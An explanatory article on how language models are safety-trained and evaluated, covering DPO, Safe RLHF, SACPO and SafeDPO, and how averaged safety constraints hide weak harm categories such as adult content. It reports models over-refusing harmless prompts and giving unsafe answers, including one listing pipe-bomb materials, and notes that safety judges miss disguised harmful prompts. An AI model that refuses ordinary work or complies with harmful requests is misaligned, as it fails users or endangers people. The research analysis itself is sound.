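# Safety, Helpfulness and Harm-Category Gaps in Safety-Trained Language Models

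## How models are trained to refuse and how the results are measured

Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a language model decline harmful requests or answer them safely. Developers apply it to most chat models before release because the models first learn from text that includes fraud, abuse and dangerous instructions. The training works on average, but a model can handle most kinds of harm well and still produce, say, adult content on request. Strengthening the training to fix such a weakness tends to make the model less useful for ordinary questions. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, documented both problems in a group of 7-billion-parameter models.

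### From predicting text to refusing

A language model starts as a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published every stage of its development. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, two shorter rounds of further training on text, and then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, pretraining and the two shorter rounds took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine.

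Pretraining yields a base model, which will continue almost any text and hardly ever refuses. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of prompts with example answers. Some of the prompts are harmful, and their example answer is a refusal, so the model learns to refuse by imitation. Safety examples make up a small part of the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, about 11,000 of them from a safety dataset named CoCoNot.

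Example answers don't show a model which other answers would be bad, so developers also train it on preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. Training on it makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Older methods first train a separate reward model on the labels, a step that direct preference optimization (DPO) skips. Both usually include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. The Olmo 3 recipe uses about 150,000 pairs at this stage.

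*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared base models with their developers' chat versions. For Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, the rate of unsafe behaviour on one multilingual test was 12.2% in the base model and 0.7% in the chat version. But the chat version also refused 82.6% of prompts that sound risky but are mostly harmless, compared with 2.1% for the base model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a similar drop in unsafe behaviour, from 19.8% to 0.8%, while its refusals on the same prompts rose only from 2.1% to 4.6%. The increase in needless refusals therefore appears to depend considerably on how the model is trained.

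The same researchers then ran both stages themselves. After fine-tuning, they had the model answer each prompt several times and paired a preferred answer with a rejected one. For harmful prompts, they preferred a refusal to an unsafe answer, and for harmless prompts, a helpful answer to a needless refusal. Only 5,088 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus came from harmful prompts, because the fine-tuned model seldom gave the unsafe answer needed to form such a pair.

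On average over 60 languages, fine-tuning the Apertus chat version cut unsafe answers from 10.3% to 3.0% but raised needless refusals from 10.3% to 13.4%. Training on the preference pairs then lowered the two rates to 1.4% and 6.3%. For Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuning raised needless refusals from 2.7% to 28.4%, and the second stage lowered them only to 19.8%.

### One pair, two labels

In such pairs, the prompt determines which response should be preferred. In other datasets, every pair is judged on two criteria, and the two judgments can conflict.

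In an invented example, a user asks how to read a partner's text messages without the partner noticing. Response A explains, in clear numbered steps, how to set up hidden message forwarding. Response B declines to help with secret surveillance, mentions that it may be illegal, and suggests ways to discuss the user's worry with the partner. An annotator asked to pick the more helpful response correctly picks A, because it does what the user asked, while an annotator asked to pick the more harmless one correctly picks B. A model trained only on the first label learns to give the steps, and a model trained only on the second learns to decline, so anyone who trains on both has to decide how much weight to give each.

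*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early study from Anthropic, collected helpfulness and harmlessness data in separate datasets. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in conversations where they wanted help, and the more harmful one in conversations where they were trying to provoke the model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge the same pair of responses separately on each criterion. They reasoned that workers asked for a single overall verdict would resolve conflicts between the two criteria differently. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, released 166,800 comparisons, some with a single overall label and some with two separate ones. Tran and colleagues trained their models on this dataset.

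### Harm categories and the safety score

A harm category is one kind of harm in a safety taxonomy, such as fraud, privacy infringement or adult content. There is no standard taxonomy. Dai and colleagues had annotators check each answer against 14 categories, while Ji and colleagues used 19 and found that some of them overlap. For example, economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55.

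The most important taxonomy for category gaps is *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which sorts about 21,000 harmful test questions into 6 broad domains, 16 categories and 66 sub-categories, with at least 200 questions in each sub-category. (Li, Dong and colleagues call the 16 categories "tasks" and the 66 sub-categories "categories".) For example, adult content is one of the 16 categories and is in the same domain as toxic content and unfair representation.

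Nobody can read thousands of answers for every model under test, so researchers hand the work to a safety judge, a second model that classifies a prompt and its response as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues trained one, MD-Judge, to go with their benchmark. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, is another, and the two do not always agree. For a prompt x and a response y, the judge returns a probability s(x, y) that the exchange is safe. Tran and colleagues count the response as safe when that probability is at least one half, and define the safety score of a model in category k as

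safety score in k = (number of responses in k with s(x, y) ≥ 0.5) / (number of responses in k).

The evaluation used 68 randomly drawn prompts from each of the 66 sub-categories, 4,488 in all. One changed verdict moves a sub-category's score by about 1.5 points, so small differences at that level mean little. The category gap is the model's mean safety score minus its score in one category. For example, a model with a mean of 92% and a score of 65% on adult content has a gap of 27 points in that category.

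Tran and colleagues used an absolute score because a mediocre model can win a comparison against a worse one. Earlier studies often relied on such comparisons, with a strong model judging which of two responses was safer.

This definition counts a refusal as safe, which is sensible for a single response but misleading for a whole model. Suppose a test has ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. The first model answers all twenty with "I can't help with that" and scores ten out of ten for safety. The second model refuses nine of the harmful prompts, gives an unsafe answer to the tenth, and answers nine of the harmless prompts well. It scores nine out of ten for safety, so it ranks below the first model. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that refuses everything as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

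### Measures of helpfulness and refusal

A safety score therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of helpfulness. The helpfulness win rate is the share of harmless prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed comparison model. Tran and colleagues took their prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests, used GPT-4 as the judge, and compared every model with the fine-tuned model they all started from. In this setup, a win rate of 50% means that the later training left the answers about as good as before. Win rates from studies with different comparison models are not directly comparable.

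The compliance rate is cruder but easier to compute. It is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers without using a refusal phrase. Tran and colleagues searched for 53 such phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "Unfortunately". This kind of search would count a condolence letter that opens with "I'm sorry for your loss" as a refusal, and a vague, evasive reply that avoids the listed phrases as an answer.

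Models can make two kinds of error: over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request, and harmful compliance, which is giving unsafe content in answer to a harmful one. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorts every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses to harmless prompts that are refusals, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of responses to harmful prompts that are unsafe compliance. In the example with twenty prompts, the model that refuses everything has an over-refusal rate of 100% and a harmful compliance rate of zero. The other model has a rate of 10% on both.

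The middle group, safe compliance, covers responses that neither refuse a harmful prompt nor do harm, such as an argument against the premise of a hateful question. OpenAI reports training GPT-5 for something close to this, with a method it calls safe-completions. How a study treats such answers can change its conclusion. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measured safety as the share of toxic prompts that a model rejects, and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content instead of missing refusals, and found practically no correlation (−0.03) between harmful compliance and over-refusal across 21 open-weight models. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the difference. Two refusal rates are also more likely to rise together than a refusal rate and a measure of what the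 model wrote.

Two standard tests measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts of ten types that are worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts to expose models that answer everything. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts in 10 categories, which Cui and colleagues produced by having a model rewrite harmful ones. It also includes a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts and a separate set of 600 toxic prompts.

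Scores on XSTest and OR-Bench need careful interpretation. Cui and colleagues found XSTest already too easy for the better models of 2024, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) has since extended it with new prompt types and conversations of up to twenty turns. OR-Bench may include harmful prompts that models should refuse. Cui and colleagues, who built it, estimated that under 2% of its prompts remained harmful after filtering, but Neuwinger and colleagues' judge model classified around 20% as harmful. That judge may be strict, but if even half of the prompts it flagged are harmful, the ideal refusal rate on OR-Bench is about 10%.

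Partial refusals also make over-refusal harder to measure. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a model that first objects to "killing time" at an airport and then lists ways to do it. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only full refusals, most of the apparent increase in over-refusal from their fine-tuning disappeared.

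Developers have also adopted paired measures of safety and over-refusal. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports scores named "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse", and Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and its over-refusal rate on benign ones.

### The Pareto frontier

When models are scored on both safety and helpfulness, they can't always be ranked from best to worst. Consider four invented models, each written as (safety score, helpfulness win rate) in percent: A (96, 40), B (88, 60), C (80, 55) and D (70, 72). B beats C on both scores, so there is no reason to choose C on these scores alone. A, B and D can't be ranked this way because in each pair, the safer model is less helpful. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other tested model is both safer and more helpful.

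Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench, where lower is better for both. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.80% for over-refusal and 0.16% for harmful compliance, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 0.26% and 29.71%, and Falcon-3-7B scored 9.47% and 0.00%. Among the four models compared here, these three are on the frontier, meaning that no other model does better on both measures. Llama-3-8B, at 11.12% and 0.30%, is not on the frontier because Qwen and Falcon each do better on both.

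If the developer of B trains it harder on safety and gets a model just like A, safety rises by 8 points and helpfulness falls by 20. This is a move along the frontier, not an overall improvement, though it may be the right choice for a children's homework service and the wrong one for a medical library. If a new method instead turns B into a model at (92, 66), a combination no earlier model offered, the frontier moves outwards. The original B is no longer on it, but A and D still are.

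In a third kind of change, a developer improves C until it matches B, which raises both scores but leaves the frontier where it was. This is easy to mistake for the second kind. A researcher who compared a new method only with C could find gains in both safety and helpfulness and wrongly conclude that the method had moved the frontier. To rule this out, researchers have to train many models with each method, from mild settings to severe ones, and compare the two resulting curves. Tran and colleagues did so by varying the strength of the KL penalty and the length of training.

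A model may lie on the frontier for helpfulness and mean safety score but well inside the frontier for helpfulness and safety on adult content, so Tran and colleagues also plotted helpfulness against the safety scores of individual categories.

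## The training objective that weighs safety against helpfulness

Tran and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, which is one term in a formula that most preference-training methods share. Methods that add safety to this formula look quite different from each other, but they mostly use the same few lines of algebra.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y | x) for the probability that a model π gives response y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is the model as it stood before this training stage, usually the fine-tuned one. The reward r(x, y) is a number that is higher for better responses. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

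average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over the training prompts and π's own responses to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when each response has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference model seldom gave. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

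Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model learns from responses that the reference model generated, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. Without the penalty, the trained model may also produce only a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

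The optimal model π* gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove that π* is optimal, we can rearrange the objective into −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a term that doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best choice of π is π*.

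The earlier example of the partner's text messages shows how β works. Suppose the only possible responses are the instructions (A) and the refusal (B), and the reference model gives each half the time. Let the reward measure helpfulness alone, with 1 for A and 0 for B. With β = 1, the probability of A rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 88%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. The same rewards move the model further from the reference model when β is smaller. A response that the reference model almost never gives needs a large reward, or a small β, to become common.

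### The DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because the sum covers every possible text. DPO gets around this in two steps. First, taking logarithms and rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The second step is an assumption about annotators, known as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that an annotator prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of the annotator's choice that uses nothing except the probabilities of the two models, and training fits it to the actual labels:

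DPO loss = −average of log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. After that, pairs that the model ranks incorrectly influence each update more than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output can degenerate without this weighting.

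β has the same effect here as in the exact solution. To predict a preference of 88%, the expression inside σ has to reach 2. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two logarithms must therefore reach 20, and with β = 0.01 it must reach 200. The same labels demand a much larger departure from the reference model when β is small.

### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

So far there is one reward, but the instructions are more helpful and the refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues separated these criteria in their 2023 method, Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by training a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a cost model on the harmlessness labels. The cost model learns which of two responses is more harmful and whether each one is harmful at all, so a positive cost marks a harmful response and a negative cost a harmless one. Flipping the sign gives a safety score, g(x,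 y), which is higher for safer responses and keeps the boundary at zero.

What Dai and colleagues wanted was the highest reward among models whose every response satisfies g(x, y) ≥ 0. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that for all possible responses, so they replaced the requirement with a weaker one:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to: average of g(x, y) ≥ 0.

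An adjustable offset makes the requirement stricter or looser.

Safe RLHF solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a standard way to fold a constraint into the quantity to maximize. The model trains on the combined score r + λ·g, where λ is zero or more, so one more unit of safety counts as much as λ units of reward. Training alternates between improving the model at the current λ and adjusting λ.

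The gradient used to update λ is the gap between the average cost and its limit, so λ rises when the model is less safe on average than the limit requires and falls towards zero when it is safer. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) derives this rule for a similar method that uses DPO in place of reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues preferred adjusting λ to using a fixed weight, which in their tests tended to over-optimize one goal at the expense of the other. By their third round of training, the model already met the constraint, and the method mostly maintained safety while helpfulness improved.

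### SACPO: helpfulness first, then safety

Safe RLHF needs reinforcement learning, two extra models and a multiplier that keeps changing during training. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that their method, SACPO, can do the same job with two ordinary DPO runs.

The argument starts from the exact solution above. For a given λ, the reward is r + λ·g, so the best model is

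π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) + λ·g(x, y)) / β ),

where ∝ means "equal after dividing by whatever makes the probabilities add up to one". The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the factors can be regrouped:

π*(y | x) ∝ [ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) ] · exp( λ·g(x, y) / β ).

After normalization, the part in square brackets is the model that training for helpfulness alone would produce. Call it π_r. Then

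π*(y | x) ∝ π_r(y | x) · exp( g(x, y) / (β/λ) ).

This has the same form as the first solution, with π_r as the reference model, g as the reward and β/λ as the strength of the KL penalty. A developer can therefore run DPO on the helpfulness labels with strength β, take the result as the new reference model, and run DPO again on the safety labels with strength β/λ. In theory, this produces the same model as joint training.

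The ratio β/λ is the effective KL penalty. A smaller ratio means stronger safety training, because it lets the safety labels move the model further from its helpful starting point. The second loss contains only the ratio, so λ needs no separate setting. With the β = 0.1 that Wachi and colleagues used for the helpfulness step, a ratio of 0.01 in the safety step corresponds to λ = 10.

The result holds in the text-message example. Suppose the instructions have a safety of −1, the refusal has a safety of +1, and β and λ are both 1. The helpfulness step brings the instructions to 73%, as before. The safety step multiplies this by exp(−1) and the refusal's 27% by exp(1), which puts the instructions at 27% after normalization. Joint training gives the instructions a combined score of 1 − 1 = 0 and the refusal 0 + 1 = 1, which also puts the instructions at 27%. Doing the safety step first gives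 27% too. With λ = 2, an effective penalty of 0.5, the instructions fall to about 5%.

The equality holds for ideal solutions, but real training only approximates them. Wachi and colleagues got broadly comparable models in either order, though the gap was noticeable when safety came first and the ratio was 0.01. They have no definite explanation but suspect limits in the model or the optimization. They also proved bounds on how far a trained model can fall short of the ideal one, which grow exponentially with the uncertainty about reward and safety, divided by β. That uncertainty is greatest for responses unlike those in the training data, so the guarantee is weakest there.

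SACPO also does not determine which λ would exactly meet the constraint. Wachi and colleagues advise against adjusting λ during training because that requires repeatedly measuring the safety of a changing model, which is slow and noisy. Instead, they trained models at a range of ratios. In a variant that needs less compute, they trained one deliberately cautious model and averaged its weights with those of the helpful model. In both cases, the safety requirement is applied only after training, when someone looks at the results and picks a model.

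### What an average requirement allows

Both methods target an average over all prompts, so excess safety in one area can offset a shortfall in another. A hypothetical example has three harm categories and requires average safety to be at least zero.

| Harm category | Share of prompts | Average safety g | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% | +4 | +2.0 |
| Privacy infringement | 30% | +3 | +0.9 |
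| Adult content | 20% | −6 | −1.2 |
| All prompts | 100% | | +1.7 |

The model passes comfortably, although its typical answer to an adult-content prompt is well on the unsafe side of the boundary. Average safety in that category could fall to −14.5 before the model failed. Under Safe RLHF, λ would now be shrinking, because the average is above the limit. Raising the limit to 2.5 wouldn't necessarily help, because the model could meet it by improving from +4 to +5.6 on fraud, with no change on adult content. The smaller a weak category's share of prompts, the less it lowers the average.

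The average permits this pattern but doesn't cause it by itself. In the exact solution, the same λ applies to every prompt, so an extra point of safety adds the same bonus in every category. But some categories need a larger bonus before a refusal becomes the likelier answer. Suppose that, for a fraud prompt, the unsafe answer has 1 point more reward than a refusal and 4 points less safety, and that the reference model gives both equally often. The refusal becomes likelier once λ is above 0.25. If the unsafe answer to an adult-content prompt instead has 5 points more reward and 2 points less safety, λ has to be above 2.5, ten times as high. With only one λ, the developer can't raise it for adult content alone. Raising it also increases the pressure towards safety on fraud prompts, where the model was already safe, and on borderline prompts where caution reduces helpfulness.

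Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named the effect "safety compensation". In their smallest example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though one answer is unsafe. They also took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe, and found that further training under the averaged constraint did not make it safer. When they instead counted every negative cost as zero, which raises the average in the small example to +2.5, the number of unsafe answers fell. The experiment concerned individual prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for categories.

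The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that safe answers can offset many harmful ones when costs are averaged. The model they judged best had an average cost of −0.58, which met the limit of zero, but they reported a spread of ±16.70. A large share of its individual answers must therefore have been on the harmful side.

Averaged constraints remain common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the Safe RLHF formulation as standard. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also starts from it, but applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead gives each training example its own multiplier, because under an average, whether the model meets the requirement on a given prompt depends on how hard the prompt is and how well the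 training data represent it. In the paper's safety experiment, every harmful prompt has a minimum probability of refusal and every harmless prompt has a maximum. The method can also relax individual requirements for a penalty, since some examples are outliers or conflict with the main task.

### SafeDPO and BSO

Two methods from 2026 include safety in a single DPO-style training run, with no reward model, cost model or changing multiplier. They need only a helpfulness preference for each pair of responses and a safe or unsafe label for each response.

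Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, returned to the requirement that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, that every response be safe. If an unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity, the exact solution gives it a probability of zero. In theory this rules out compensation altogether, provided that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. In practice, the method edits the preference pairs:

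- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Ordinary DPO then runs on the edited pairs, except that when a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response, the loss subtracts a safety margin Δ from the expression inside σ. The model must then separate the two responses by Δ more to reach the same loss. For example, once the expression reaches 10, a pair without a margin has almost no further influence on training, but with Δ = 10 it has as much influence as a pair has at the start of ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues proved that the margin leaves the ideal solution unchanged, since the ideal separation is already infinite. The margin does affect training runs of limited length, and a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. The strict requirement also came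 with more over-refusal than the averaged methods did.

BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization) subtracts a fixed number of reward points, C, from an unsafe response. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) worked out in *BSO* how much more likely one response should be than another in the ideal model. This ratio is the product of three factors: the same ratio in the reference model, a factor for how strongly people prefer one response as more helpful, and a factor for the difference in safety. Training brings the model's own ratios close to these targets, so they call the method density-ratio matching. One of several ways to measure the mismatch gives the SafeDPO loss, with C in place of Δ, so the safety margin can be read as the number of reward points an unsafe response loses.

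Using a finite C on the original pairs would make unsafe responses rarer but wouldn't rule them out, and a very large C makes training numerically unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore swap and drop pairs as SafeDPO does, and keep a moderate C as the margin. They also prefer a mismatch measure that gives extra weight to pairs where a safe response beats an unsafe one.

Neither method distinguishes between harm categories. The margin is the same for every unsafe response, and the loss is still an average over pairs, so a common category has more influence on training than a rare one. Dropping pairs could add to the imbalance. If the model that supplied the responses was weak on adult content, both responses to a prompt in that category would often be unsafe, and the category most in need of training would lose the most pairs.

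## How a good average hides a weak harm category

A model can meet an averaged safety requirement and still be weak against one kind of harm, but this possibility doesn't prove that trained models have such weaknesses. In February 2025, Tran and colleagues looked for them in a group of published models. Each model answered the 4,488 SALAD-Bench prompts (68 per sub-category), and both MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3 classified the answers.

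All the models derive from a copy of Alpaca-7B, a 2023 chat model that is small and weak by current standards. This copy had received only supervised fine-tuning and is the starting model in the table below. Beaver v1, v2 and v3 come from three rounds of Safe RLHF, and the SACPO model comes from SACPO's two DPO runs.

| Percent | Starting model | Beaver v1 | Beaver v2 | Beaver v3 | SACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
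| Helpfulness win rate | 50.0 | 59.7 | 40.3 | 58.5 | 68.2 |
| **MD-Judge** | | | | | |
| Privacy infringement | 22.8 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Fraud | 33.8 | 86.4 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| Security threats | 29.4 | 79.1 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 88.2 |
| Adult content | 29.9 | 53.9 | 77.9 | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| Mean of all 16 categories | 46.5 | 85.4 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| Gap for adult content (points) | 16.6 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 33.2 | 35.7 |
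| **Llama Guard 3** | | | | | |
| Adult content | 52.0 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 92.6 | 78.9 |
| Mean of all 16 categories | 59.7 | 91.9 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| Gap for adult content (points) | 7.7 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 16.5 |

The means give all 16 categories equal weight.

### One weak category among sixteen

Adult content is the weakest category for all four trained models, whichever judge scores them. Under MD-Judge, the starting model did worse in four other categories, and worst in privacy infringement. SACPO then gained 71 points on privacy infringement but only 26 on adult content. Training made the model safer in both categories, but the gap for adult content grew from 16.6 to 35.7 points.

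SACPO's mean of 91.6% barely reflects its score of 55.9% on adult content. Its other 15 categories average 93.9%. Raising adult content to that level, a gain of 38 points, would add only 38/16, or about 2.4 points, to the mean. A perfect score on adult content would add 2.8 points. If SACPO gave an unsafe answer to every adult-content prompt, its mean would still be 88.1%, higher than beaver v1's.

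An average over prompts would change even less. The scores imply that adult content has 204 prompts, or three sub-categories of 68. SACPO's score of 0.559 is 114 out of 204, and the other nine adult-content scores in the table also match whole numbers of answers out of 204. The total can't be 68 or 136, because no whole number of answers out of either gives beaver v1's 0.539. Adult content is therefore about 4.5% of the 4,488 prompts, and the same 38-point improvement would raise the average over prompts by only 1.7 points.

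### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Beaver v1 was more helpful and much safer than the starting model, but it gave unsafe answers to almost half of the adult-content prompts. The second round of training raised the share of safe answers to 77.9% for adult content and to at least 94.9% for every other category. Tran and colleagues consider beaver v2 the only one of these models that is safe enough on all topics. That assessment is generous, because MD-Judge still classified its answers to more than a fifth of the adult-content prompts as unsafe.

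Beaver v2 was also less helpful than the model it started from, with a win rate of only 40.3%. The third round, which produced beaver v3, brought the win rate back up to 58.5%, while the mean safety score fell by just 1.2 points. Adult content accounts for more than four-fifths of that drop. Its score fell by 15.6 points, while the other 15 categories lost an average of only 0.2 points each.

The three versions show how a mean can hide a loss concentrated in one category. They are not a controlled experiment on the trade-off, because each round used new data as well as further training.

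The models' answers to a question in this category about their feelings on sexual bondage give some idea of what changed. Beaver v1 replied enthusiastically in the first person. Beaver v2 said it was uncomfortable with the idea and did not want to explore it. Beaver v3 described bondage as an intimate experience that can bring a couple closer, and stressed trust and consent. Whether beaver v3's reply is unsafe depends on the policy. A service for children would want to block it, but a relationship counsellor might consider it harmless.

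Some failures in other categories are easier to condemn. SACPO scored 88.2% on security threats, yet when asked how a pipe bomb is made, it listed materials. A safety score counts both kinds of failure equally, so the category with the lowest score isn't necessarily the one with the most dangerous answers.

### How solid the gap is

With 204 prompts, chance noticeably affects a category score. The standard error of SACPO's score is the square root of 0.559 × 0.441 / 204, or about 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.8 points, for a 95% interval from 49% to 63%. The same calculation gives 85% to 92% for security threats, SACPO's second-weakest category under MD-Judge. Chance in the choice of prompts can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

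Chance could explain some of the smaller differences in the table. SACPO and beaver v1 differ by four adult-content answers out of 204. Beaver v3 scores 8.4 points above beaver v1, but the margin of error for a difference between two such scores is about 9.5 points, so two more rounds of Safe RLHF may have made little difference in this category. Only beaver v2 is clearly better than the other trained models under MD-Judge.

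The choice of judge affects SACPO's adult-content score more than chance does. Llama Guard 3 classified 161 of the 204 answers as safe, 47 more than MD-Judge did. The resulting score of 78.9% has a 95% interval from 73% to 85%, which does not overlap with MD-Judge's. In SACPO's other 15 categories, the two judges never differ by more than 5.4 points. Switching to Llama Guard 3 cuts the category gap by more than half, from 35.7 to 16.5 points.

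Beaver v3's relapse also nearly disappears under Llama Guard 3. The number of safe adult-content answers fell from 192 to 189, and the mean over all categories rose slightly. By this measure, the third round made the model far more helpful with almost no loss of safety. Citing beaver v2 and v3 as evidence that safety on adult content reduces helpfulness therefore relies on MD-Judge's standard.

A judge's errors can even create a measured gap between categories in which a model is equally safe. Suppose a model answers 90% of prompts safely in both fraud and adult content. The judge flags 90% of the unsafe answers in each category, but it also flags 5% of the safe answers on fraud and 30% of the safe answers on adult content. The measured safety scores are then 86.5% for fraud and 64% for adult content, a gap of 22.5 points.

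In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured errors of this kind in seven automated judges. They built a test in Chinese from 538 basic prompts and 8,877 disguised versions, which hide the harmful request in, for example, role play, encoded text or acrostics. Several strong language models supplied reference labels for the answers, and three human experts checked samples of these labels. On the disguised prompts, MD-Judge detected 46.8% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 4, the successor to the judge that Tran and colleagues used, detected 43.1% and wrongly flagged 8.1%.

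The judges did much better on the basic prompts than on the disguised ones. On the basic prompts, they disagreed with the reference labels on fewer than 8% of answers in 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and harm category. On the disguised prompts, disagreement was highest in a residual category called "Other", followed by sexual and vulgar content. This suggests that sexual content is difficult for automated judges, which would fit the large disagreement over SACPO. But the disguised prompts were in Chinese, so their error rates can't be used to correct scores from an English test.

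Although MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3 disagree on how safe the five models are on adult content, they rank them in the same order: beaver v2, beaver v3, SACPO, beaver v1 and the starting model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes something similar on a larger scale. It combined the prompts of each of five popular safety benchmarks with the scoring method of each, and applied all 25 combinations to 13 open models. The scoring methods introduced more variation than the prompts, but the benchmarks still ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content. Their rankings did not agree well on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where more depends on context.

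*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) provides a check that doesn't rely on an automated judge, because it uses prompts and responses that people rated for severity in four categories (sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence). Overall, 61% of the responses were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were equally severe and 3% were worse. Harm persisted most often in sexual content, mainly because models complied at the prompt's level of severity. The study covers different models and only four categories, but it makes it less likely that the weakness on adult content is purely a product of MD-Judge. SACPO probably has a real gap there, though the two judges' results only narrow its size to between about 16 and 36 points.

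### Newer and larger models

Alpaca-7B is old, so current models might not share its weaknesses. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of newer models. It ran 46 tests on 121 models, which range from under 1 billion to over 100 billion parameters and include recent families such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The tests fall into nine areas, and many of the tests divide their prompts into categories.

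Deniz and colleagues measured the gap between a model's best and worst categories within each test, then averaged it across models. The average gap was 16.8 points for safety alignment, the area closest to the safety score. By the same measure, SACPO has a gap of 42.6 points under MD-Judge and 20.4 under Llama Guard 3. Uneven safety is therefore common in newer models, but SACPO was more uneven than average.

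Part of the 16.8 points must be chance, because the worst of many small categories will look bad even if a model is equally safe in all of them. One of the tests has 550 prompts in 14 categories, about 39 in each. On that test, a model with a true safety of 95% in every category would still show a gap of about 11 points on average. The effect is smaller on tests with fewer, larger categories.

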